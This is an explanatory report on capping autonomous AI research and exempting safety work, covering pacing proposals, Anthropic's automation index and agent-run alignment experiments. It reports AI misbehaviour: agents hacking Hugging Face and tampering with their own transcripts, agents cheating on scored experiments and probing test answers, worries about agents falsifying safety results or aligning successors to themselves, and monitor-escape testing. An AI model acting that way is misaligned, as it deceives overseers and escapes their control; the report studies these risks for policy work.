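# Exempting alignment and safety research from caps on autonomous AI research

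## Caps on autonomous AI research and where an exemption fits

An autonomy cap limits the share of AI research and development that AI agents may do without human direction. An AI agent is a system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps by writing code, running programs, reading the results and choosing what to try next. An exemption leaves a defined class of research out of the cap or gives it a higher cap. Here, that class is safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Calls to slow AI development grew louder in 2026, as the leading AI companies handed more of their research to their own models, and an autonomy cap is one possible way to slow it.

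### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities. Researchers think of ideas and decide which to pursue, for example that a certain kind of practice data will make a model better at arithmetic. They design an experiment to test the idea, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiment, using a single command if it is small, and otherwise spreading it over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. The biggest jobs are the training runs that produce a new model, which can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Evaluation, which means measuring what a model can do and how it behaves, follows the same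 steps, but the model itself is what researchers study.

Agents can take over any of this, to different degrees. In the arithmetic experiment, a researcher might write the code herself and ask a model to find a bug. She might split the job with an agent and review each part as it comes back. Or she might tell the agent in one sentence to find out whether the new data helps, and read its report the next morning. In that last case, she set the goal and saw the outcome, while the agent chose the size of the test, wrote the code, dealt with the crashes and decided what counted as an improvement. That is roughly what autonomous research means today, though an agent could also choose the question.

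The evidence that agents can do such work is stronger for some activities than for others. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. It is harder to test whether agents can choose good research ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that the available benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, although in one early experiment AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better.

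### Kinds of research and kinds of limit

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply, for example by rewriting training code so that the same training needs half the computing time. Safety research includes alignment, evaluation, monitoring and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). One example is a monitor that reads an agent's actions and blocks those that look like hacking. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, for instance by changing a model's training so that it stops faking results when it cannot finish a job. These definitions classify research by its purpose, which can differ from its effects. For example, training a model not to fake results also makes it a better product.

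An autonomy cap limits how much of the research AI agents may do. Under a limit on computing power alone, a developer could let agents do all of it within the hardware allowance. A limit on model capability restricts the models that the research produces. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues list the option of restricting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. A waiting period bars a new, more capable model from helping to improve later models for a set time, after which it may do as much of the work as the developer likes.

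An autonomy cap ties the volume of research to the number of tasks that people can direct. If people direct *H* tasks and at most a fraction *c* of all tasks may be autonomous, the total cannot exceed *H*/(1 − *c*). With 700 human-directed tasks and a 30% cap, the ceiling is 1,000 tasks, however many agents the developer could run. A 90% cap would allow 7,000. Exempt research is not subject to this ceiling, so computing power becomes its main limit. The ceiling can also rise without a change in the cap, because a person with good AI tools directs more tasks than a person without them.

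### The two reasons for a cap

In a 2026 report on pacing automated research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes two ways automation could add to the risks of AI. It could make dangers arrive sooner, before anyone has built the defences, and it could reduce human oversight.

The worry about speed comes from a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at research enlarge a developer's research workforce, which then builds better systems. But each advance tends to take more effort than the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues express the balance between these effects as a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress slows over time when *r* is below 1, keeps its pace at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation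 and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

Those conditions matter a great deal. The estimates rest on limited data, and the loop might not work at all if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, though the evidence on this is unclear. But even a much smaller acceleration could outpace safeguards that depend on slow physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but somebody would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

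The worry about oversight applies however fast research moves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Agents produce more code and decisions than people can review, and researchers who stop doing the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Automation could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and free up people's time for checking. In July 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, about 1,200 unsupervised OpenAI agents that were supposed to take a cybersecurity test in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board. They hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. These agents were taking a test rather than doing research, so the case is only an analogy for automated research.

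People who want a cap mainly because they worry about speed will tend to accept an exemption for safety research. Safeguards are running late, so there is little reason to cap work on them and some reason to hurry it, except where that work also advances capabilities. People who want a cap mainly because they worry about oversight have no such reason to favor safety research, and they will ask who is supervising the exempt agents. Safety research may even need more supervision, because *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents with the wrong goals could falsify the results of critical safety experiments to hide those goals.

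### From the 2024 red line to the 2026 letter

In 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line through the International Dialogues on AI Safety that would bar any AI system from improving itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and help. This was a prohibition rather than a quota, and it did not define approval. A year later, Clymer and colleagues observed that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. For example, it might not count as meaningful approval if a manager signs off on a month of agents' work in one afternoon.

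Clymer and colleagues gathered 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policy for a two-day workshop on the problem. Their four recommendations asked developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are made, detect agents that misuse computing power, tell governments quickly about catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft. None of these limits the share of work that agents may do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues came closest to such a limit in March 2026, when they named mandatory minimum levels of human involvement in AI research, which would cap the agents' share, as something policymakers might have to decide on.

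The idea of slowing automated research reached a much wider audience in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down but did not specify a cap or an exemption. IFP called the term "pacing" vague and interpreted it as setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encouraging developers that cross one to move resources to other work, including safety.

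As of the end of November 2026, no law or company policy appears to cap autonomous AI research. The closest laws concern disclosure. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and conclude that existing reporting rules either cover companies' internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what companies must report.

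Anthropic has gone further than the law requires in other ways. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability gains. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. By the time it reached the threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. The plan does not cap the share of research that agents may do.

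Anthropic also has a waiting period, one of the voluntary steps described in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of the essay, a new model that advances the frontier must wait 14 days before it may help with research on its successors, but it may do safety work from the start. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder and critic cited in that article, objects that such a law would make the regulator the single point of failure. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow every developer except a favourite. Both objections would apply to an autonomy cap.

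### How much research agents lead now

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is the best available measure of what a cap would limit. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the headline figure for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The fullest press account, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes. Claude then studied how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model graded each task on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy) devised by the research organisation Epoch AI.

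Claude "leads" a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The share of such work rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August, though Chan, Winter and colleagues date the 1% figure to March. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a weakness because a grader might share the blind spots of the system it grades.

How much research a cap covers depends on whether a regulator takes "without human direction" to mean AL5, AL4 or something looser. In August, Claude did none of Anthropic's measured work at AL5, a quarter at AL4, and more than 90% at the level of collaboration or above. Human supervision can be thin even at AL4. Anthropic's monitoring flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them go to a person.

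No later value of the index seems to have appeared. The newer evidence is about speed and comes from METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that people remain in control and use AI largely as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. If that is right, a cap on tasks that agents lead would leave much of the current speed-up unaffected, and the case for a cap rests more on the trend toward autonomous work.

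Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. However, METR's data included unreleased models.

### A 30% cap on 1,000 tasks

Suppose a regulator caps autonomous work at 30% of a developer's research tasks and counts a task as autonomous when an agent leads it, as Anthropic defines leading. The developer has 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are safety research. With no exemption, agents may lead any 300 tasks, so the developer could have them lead 300 capabilities tasks and have people lead all the safety research.

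Now the regulator adds that safety tasks do not count. This could mean that the cap applies only to the other 800 tasks, so agents may lead 240 capabilities tasks and all 200 safety tasks. Or it could mean that autonomous safety work does not use up the allowance, which remains 30% of all 1,000 tasks.

| Rule | Capabilities tasks agents may lead | Safety tasks agents may lead | Most that agents may lead, of 1,000 |
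|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | up to 300 | what is left of the 300 | 300 (30%) |
| Safety tasks left out of the calculation | 240 | 200 | 440 (44%) |
| Safety tasks left out of the autonomous tally only | 300 | 200 | 500 (50%) |

One short phrase in a rule can therefore lower the limit on agent-led capabilities research from 300 tasks to 240 or leave it unchanged. A regulator would have to choose between these versions and judge whether the extra safety work is worth the drawbacks. These figures also assume that all 200 exempt tasks are safety research. If 50 of them were really capabilities work, agents under the stricter version would be leading 290 of 850 capabilities tasks, or 34%. It is unclear whether an outsider could tell the two kinds of research apart, how a rule should treat projects that are both, and who would notice if the developer reported 400 safety tasks next year. Another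 open question is whether agents should lead all 200 safety tasks, since part of the reason for the cap was that people are losing sight of what agents do.

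## Choosing the form of the exemption

No published proposal seems to pair an autonomy cap with an exemption for safety research. The closest proposals would slow AI research by other means, such as limiting computing power or keeping the newest models out of research for a while. Some of them exempt safety research by name. Others reserve resources for it, give developers a reason to move into it, or treat it like any other research. Anyone drafting an exemption can borrow from these proposals, but a rule that sets aside computing power for safety work, for example, does not settle how much of that work agents may do on their own.

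### Dividing up computing power

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) has the widest range of options. Under one option, a frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run existing models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, though it could donate the safety share to outside nonprofits instead. At most 5% would remain for capabilities research, including training new models. The company would also have to agree not to train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others, since either would let it continue capabilities work through outsiders.

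The 25% is a reserved share, not an exemption. This option does not limit how much research agents do, so there is no limit from which to exempt safety research. Agents could do all the capabilities research that fits into the remaining 5%, while people did all the safety research.

The group wants companies to publish the safety work because it expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and it doubts that a regulator could separate the two. Auditors would check only that the work is public, on the theory that a company won't pay for capabilities research and then share it with its competitors. But a company may keep its production code and best algorithms out of its safety experiments if publishing would leak them, and the experiments would then reveal less about the models people use.

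AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm even if the company spent all of it on capabilities. The company would publish every result and all code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, case by case, but the auditors would have to make sure that any capabilities progress was still made public. The share would rise to 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress. The group considers a version without publication competitive with this one. Auditors would verify that the work is safety research, estimate how much the company would gain from using any capabilities insights in its own models, and adjust the share accordingly.

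To model the effects, the group assumed that the 25% of computing spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capabilities research. This would double the effective share for capabilities from 5% to 10%. The group does not claim to have measured this spillover.

The group's simplest option is a temporary pause, in which companies might have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for their own safety experiments. The group would like to reserve a minimum amount of computing power for safety research here too, but it worries that safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research and that real safety work can also advance capabilities.

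In November, two of the group's members, Larsen and Dean (2026), proposed a different way of doing the accounting in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share that goes to capabilities research. Safety research counts as "non-capabilities R&D", which the cap doesn't cover, so it needs no named exception. The plan doesn't oblige anyone to do more safety research, though. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%. Non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%, but most of the freed computing power goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of very rapid progress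 that automated research might cause, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable.

### Holding back the newest models

AI Futures Project also proposes limiting which models may conduct or assist AI research. Its best guess is to allow only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A company could then use its computing power as it liked, but auditors would need to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. The group would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit. It also suggests combining the age limit with the published safety share and banning safety research on the rest of the company's computing power. An auditor who found a new model doing safety research would then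 mainly have to check whether it was running on the published share.

The group says the nine-month rule has the advantage of delaying the point at which AI systems could sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. This is also an argument against the exception for safety research, because an AI system that wanted to shape its successor would probably find alignment research the most useful place to work. The exception makes more sense if the aim is to slow capabilities. The group expects the rule to have its largest effects if progress becomes very fast. In its model, progress under the rule is faster at low capability levels and slower at high ones than under the minimum shares of computing power.

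A waiting period is a milder version of the same idea. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, companies could not use a much more capable new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The rule does not mention safety research, but it leaves most such research unrestricted because it forbids only the improvement of capabilities.

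According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic's 14-day trial rules out using a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but exempts alignment, security and safety work by name.

These wordings could produce different results. Suppose a new model helps researchers find out why agents fake their results, and the fix also makes the next model a better programmer. A ban on using the model to enhance capabilities might cover that project because of its effect, while a ban on research with that aim would not. The company itself decides whether the ban covers a project. Tech Trenches notes that the essay says an evaluator could judge this, but that the essay does not say anyone checks the 14 days, records which jobs used the new model or publishes that record. Evaluators working inside the companies may also see less than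 planned. The commentator thezvi writes that companies have not given them full employee access, partly to protect intellectual property.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively. These are medians from wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement of a model. Lifland acknowledges that both assumptions are generous. Amodei wants the wait to apply only to significantly more capable models, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay cites no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit.

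Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. This roughly agrees with Lifland, but it is weak confirmation because both rely on the same model. They attribute the small effect to research continuing with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

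Exempting safety researchers from a 14-day wait gives them little, because the model they would use in the meantime is almost as good. With a nine-month wait they would fall much further behind, so the exemption would be worth far more to them. It would also be worth more to a company that wanted to pass off capabilities research as safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period over time.

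### Thresholds, risk limits and a treaty

The Institute for Progress plan takes effect only when a developer crosses a threshold for dangerous automated research. The government would then reward the developer for moving resources to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. The safety research would make further automation safer, either by improving the models themselves or by making society more resilient to them. Wider use could mean serving more customers or building applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

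This plan reallocates resources but does not exempt safety research from a limit. It recommends safety research as a destination for the resources, but a developer could move everything into serving customers instead. IFP leaves open how best to divide the resources and whether the government should influence the division. Its thresholds also apply to activities, so a safety project could cross one. For example, agents that practise escaping from a monitor to test it are doing safety research, but a regulator might well list that activity as dangerous.

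Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the plan, that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They want any intervention to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Both tests are useful for judging an exemption. A careful company that classifies borderline projects as capabilities work loses out to one that classifies them as safety work, and an official who rules on each project gains power over the companies.

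AI Futures Project's most ambitious option treats all kinds of research alike. The government would set a maximum level of risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk. A company could lower its estimate by using safer but less efficient designs, monitoring its agents more closely or giving a named person the power to withdraw a model. With a strong enough safety case (an argument that its activities are safe), it could also go ahead with capabilities research. The group acknowledges that companies would have little reason to do alignment research that would only help years later, because the assessors would look mainly at the near term.

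In August the group considered a well-run risk limit the ideal system, but by November it was arguing against starting with one. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Similarly, thezvi thinks a company like xAI or Meta could probably game the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. Lifland and Westover both prefer other ways of pacing for now, and Lifland specifically defends caps on computing power, which are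 cruder but don't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes nobody should build superintelligence until there is a safe way to do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that several current models exceed, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.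 Inspectors would enforce this through interviews, whistleblowers and other means.

Safety research that does neither of these things remains legal. The treaty depends on this research, since the halt is supposed to last until the critical problems in alignment are solved. But the ban applies to research based on what it leads to, so good intentions would not necessarily protect researchers. An alignment method that also made training much more efficient could fall under the ban, and a safety experiment that trained a model with 10^23 operations would ordinarily need approval. The treaty would also stop AI progress well before agents could automate AI research, so the question of how much safety research agents may do alone would hardly arise as it does now.

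Side by side, the proposals treat safety research as follows.

| Proposal | What it limits | How it treats safety research |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, shares of computing power | Leaves at most 5% for capabilities research | Reserves 25% for published safety work; no exemption |
| AI Futures Project, nine-month rule | Newer models in AI research | Wants an exemption, but only if companies can't game it |
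| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Estimated risk per company | Makes no distinction |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of computing power for capabilities research | Leaves it uncapped by definition |
| IFP | Dangerous automated research above a threshold | Rewards moving resources to it; no exemption |
| Amodei, 60 to 90 days | New models used to improve capabilities | Leaves most of it outside through the wording |
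| Anthropic, 14 days | New models used for capabilities research | Exempts it by name |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Allows what the bans don't cover |

### Four forms under an autonomy cap

A drafter can choose from four forms in these plans. Three lift or loosen a limit for safety research, and the fourth, a reserved share, requires developers to do some. The forms differ in what a regulator has to measure and in what developers have an incentive to do.

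A **full exemption** takes safety research out of the cap. Larsen and Dean's accounting does the same with the computing power used for safety research. A regulator has to classify every task as safety or capabilities, then measure how much of the capabilities work is led by agents. It doesn't have to track how autonomous the safety work is, which saves effort but means that people could stop supervising that work without anyone noticing. The exemption is meant to encourage developers to hand more safety research to agents, but it also gives them a reason to classify more of their work as safety.

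The earlier developer with 1,000 tasks illustrates that second gain. If a 30% cap excludes its 200 safety tasks, agents may lead all 200 of those and 30% of the other 800, or 440 in total. If the developer relabels 50 capabilities tasks as safety, the limit rises to 250 plus 30% of 750, or 475. Each relabelled task raises the limit by 0.7 of a task.

A **higher cap** keeps a limit on safety research but sets it above the general one. None of the plans above has such a rule. With a cap of 60% for safety research, agents could lead 240 capabilities tasks and 120 safety tasks, and people would direct the other 80 safety tasks. Relabelling 50 capabilities tasks as safety research would raise the agent-led total from 360 to 375, a gain of 15 instead of the 35 under a full exemption. The relabelled tasks would also compete with real safety research for a limited number of agent-led places.

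Under a separate cap for safety research, unlike a full exemption, the amount of safety research still depends on how many tasks people can direct. If they direct 80 safety tasks, a 60% cap on the share led by agents allows at most 200 safety tasks in total, and an 80% cap allows at most 400. The regulator also has more work, because it must classify tasks and measure autonomy in both safety research and other research. Developers have a reason to keep people involved in safety research, since each additional task that people direct lets agents lead more. They also have a reason to count a quick glance at an agent's report as human direction, so the definition of direction would matter more than under a full exemption.

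With a **reserved share**, the regulator measures how much of a developer's computing power goes to safety research. If the developer has to publish that research, the regulator can check publication instead of classifying each project. Because the developer gets credit for the computing power it uses, an experiment that uses a lot counts for more than a clever one that uses little, whether or not it finds anything out. A developer that has to publish will also prefer projects that it doesn't mind competitors seeing.

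An exemption helps a developer that wants to do more safety research than the cap allows. A reserved share is meant for a developer that would rather spend its resources on capabilities, since an exemption would not lead it to do more safety research. If real companies divide their computing power as in Larsen and Dean's example, with 64% for capabilities research and 4% for all other research, their priorities hold safety research back more than any cap would. But a reserved share could also conflict with a cap. If a regulator reserved 25% of computing power for safety research and let agents lead only 30% of that share, a developer without enough people to direct more experiments would have to make each experiment bigger to use up the share.

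The fourth form gives **access to newer models for safety work only**. It is an exception to a waiting period or an age limit, so a regulator with only an autonomy cap would have to add one. The regulator must know when each model finished training, when an update is large enough to count as a new model, and which jobs each model has done. It must also classify the jobs, but only those that use restricted models, which could be far fewer than all the developer's research tasks, at least while the waiting period is short.

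A developer benefits from giving its safety researchers the best tools early, and perhaps from choosing safety projects whose results will later help with capabilities. During its waiting period, a model could build better tests of whether agents finish long programming jobs honestly, and the developer could use those tests to train the next model after the wait. The access rule would not prevent this unless it also covered the results.

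The choice depends partly on why the regulator wants a cap. If the aim is to gain time, a full exemption or early access to new models keeps the most safety research going. If the aim is to make sure people understand what agents are doing, a higher cap is better, because it is the only one of the four forms that itself requires people to keep directing some of the exempt research. A reserved share suits either aim and is probably the easiest to enforce, but it would have to be combined with an exemption, since on its own it leaves safety research under the same autonomy cap as other research.

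The right form also depends on how long the limit will last. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable and expects that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. A loosely worded exemption can't do much damage in a few months, but over several years even modest spillover from exempt research adds up, and companies have time to learn where the definitions are weak.

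### What the politics allow

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that the politics of pacing will remain confused until someone explains what it means in practice. Opponents will accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters will claim benefits that would never appear. Pacing means choosing a speed, whereas pausing AI and resuming later from a worse position seems like a blunder to Leicht. But saying "pace the frontier" is much easier than defending any particular mechanism, and if nobody works out the details in advance, policymakers will adopt a flawed version.

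Without an exemption for safety research, opponents can fairly say that a cap would hold back the work that is supposed to make AI safe. A vague exemption answers that objection on paper, but supporters might then promise more safety research than the rule would deliver. AI Futures Project argues that rules with simple numbers are harder for a government to abuse, because a limit on computing power applies equally to every frontier company, whereas bias in a risk assessment is hard to prove. That favours reserving a share for safety research over a full exemption that an official has to interpret project by project.

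Passing any of this into law would be difficult. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin thinks getting the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster is probably possible. But President Trump opposes pacing and binding AI rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat in favor, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that getting them would be hard, or would mean weakening the rules until they weren't especially useful.

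For the next two years, companies may write most of the exemptions themselves. Anthropic's 14-day rule seems to be the only one in force so far. If Congress looked for existing wording in a hurry, it would find an exemption for alignment, security and safety work that lets the company decide its limits.

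## Estimating what the exemption would gain and cost

The gain from an exemption depends on whether agents can do useful safety research. Anthropic has published two experiments in which its agents outscored human safety researchers, and a group of mostly academic researchers has published one in which agents wrote two poor papers. In all three, agents worked for days with little human help. The main difference is that Anthropic chose problems where a program could score each attempt.

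### Safety problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents repair ten common faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), revealing private information, and complying with harmful requests when tricked. The study used faults that public benchmarks already measure so that agents could see whether a repair had worked.

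For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Then five more, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, searched for a fix in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, picked a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others before trying its next idea. Before each run, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

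The score is the share of the "safety gap" that a method closes. For example, a method that raises a model's benchmark score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero. They also excluded any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

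For all ten faults, the top repair method improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly every case to Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in long adversarial conversations and looks for bad behaviour. Aiming at several benchmarks at once seems to matter, because the result did not generalise when agents worked on only one.

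For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed fixes for seven of the ten faults. They had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the faults. Each could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the 30 proposals and scored them the same way. On each of the seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

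This comparison favours the agents. The researchers never saw a result and so could not improve their ideas, while the agents learned from roughly 150 scored attempts per fault. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the chosen method look better than it is. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct contest. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

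Human guidance didn't help, which is more relevant to an autonomy cap. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. But the agents were mostly refining known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used variations of one published approach, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

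Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what an AI company would want. They had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, taken before it had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the training targeted Petri, the same test used to measure success, and the score covers only the ten faults, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's full training.

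A check of the agents' 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and in a few it tried to disguise a banned method. None of the cheating attempts were among the reported results. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that future ones might.

The paper also lists limits that matter for an exemption. The benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use. Nobody tested whether the repairs survive the heavy further training that companies do, or whether they damaged abilities outside the three areas checked. Researchers at the leading AI companies might have produced better ideas than the 28 volunteers. The results also cover only faults that people already know about and can measure.

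### What 97% against 23% means

The earlier experiment, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is better known. IFP cites it as evidence that AI systems are acquiring good research judgement. IFP summarises the result as a 97% performance improvement for Anthropic's models against 23% for two human researchers, but the paper's percentages don't measure an improvement in performance.

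The problem was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model labelled the training data, often wrongly, and a larger model learned from those labels. If the larger model ended up no better than its teacher, the method scored 0. If it did as well as it would have with correct labels, the method scored 1. A score of 0.97 means the method closed 97% of the gap between those two results.

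Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, so the two time budgets were similar only in calendar days. The agents could also invent new methods and submit as many answers as they liked for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their final test more like practice material. Some agents trained many copies of a model and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

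How well the methods worked on new tasks and models is more informative than the headline result. Anthropic's April summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method, which the agents had developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made performance on code worse. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, and it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect the trial was too limited, since it tested one idea with one simple way of scoring it. But the models in the original experiment were much smaller than commercial ones, and Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they are given.

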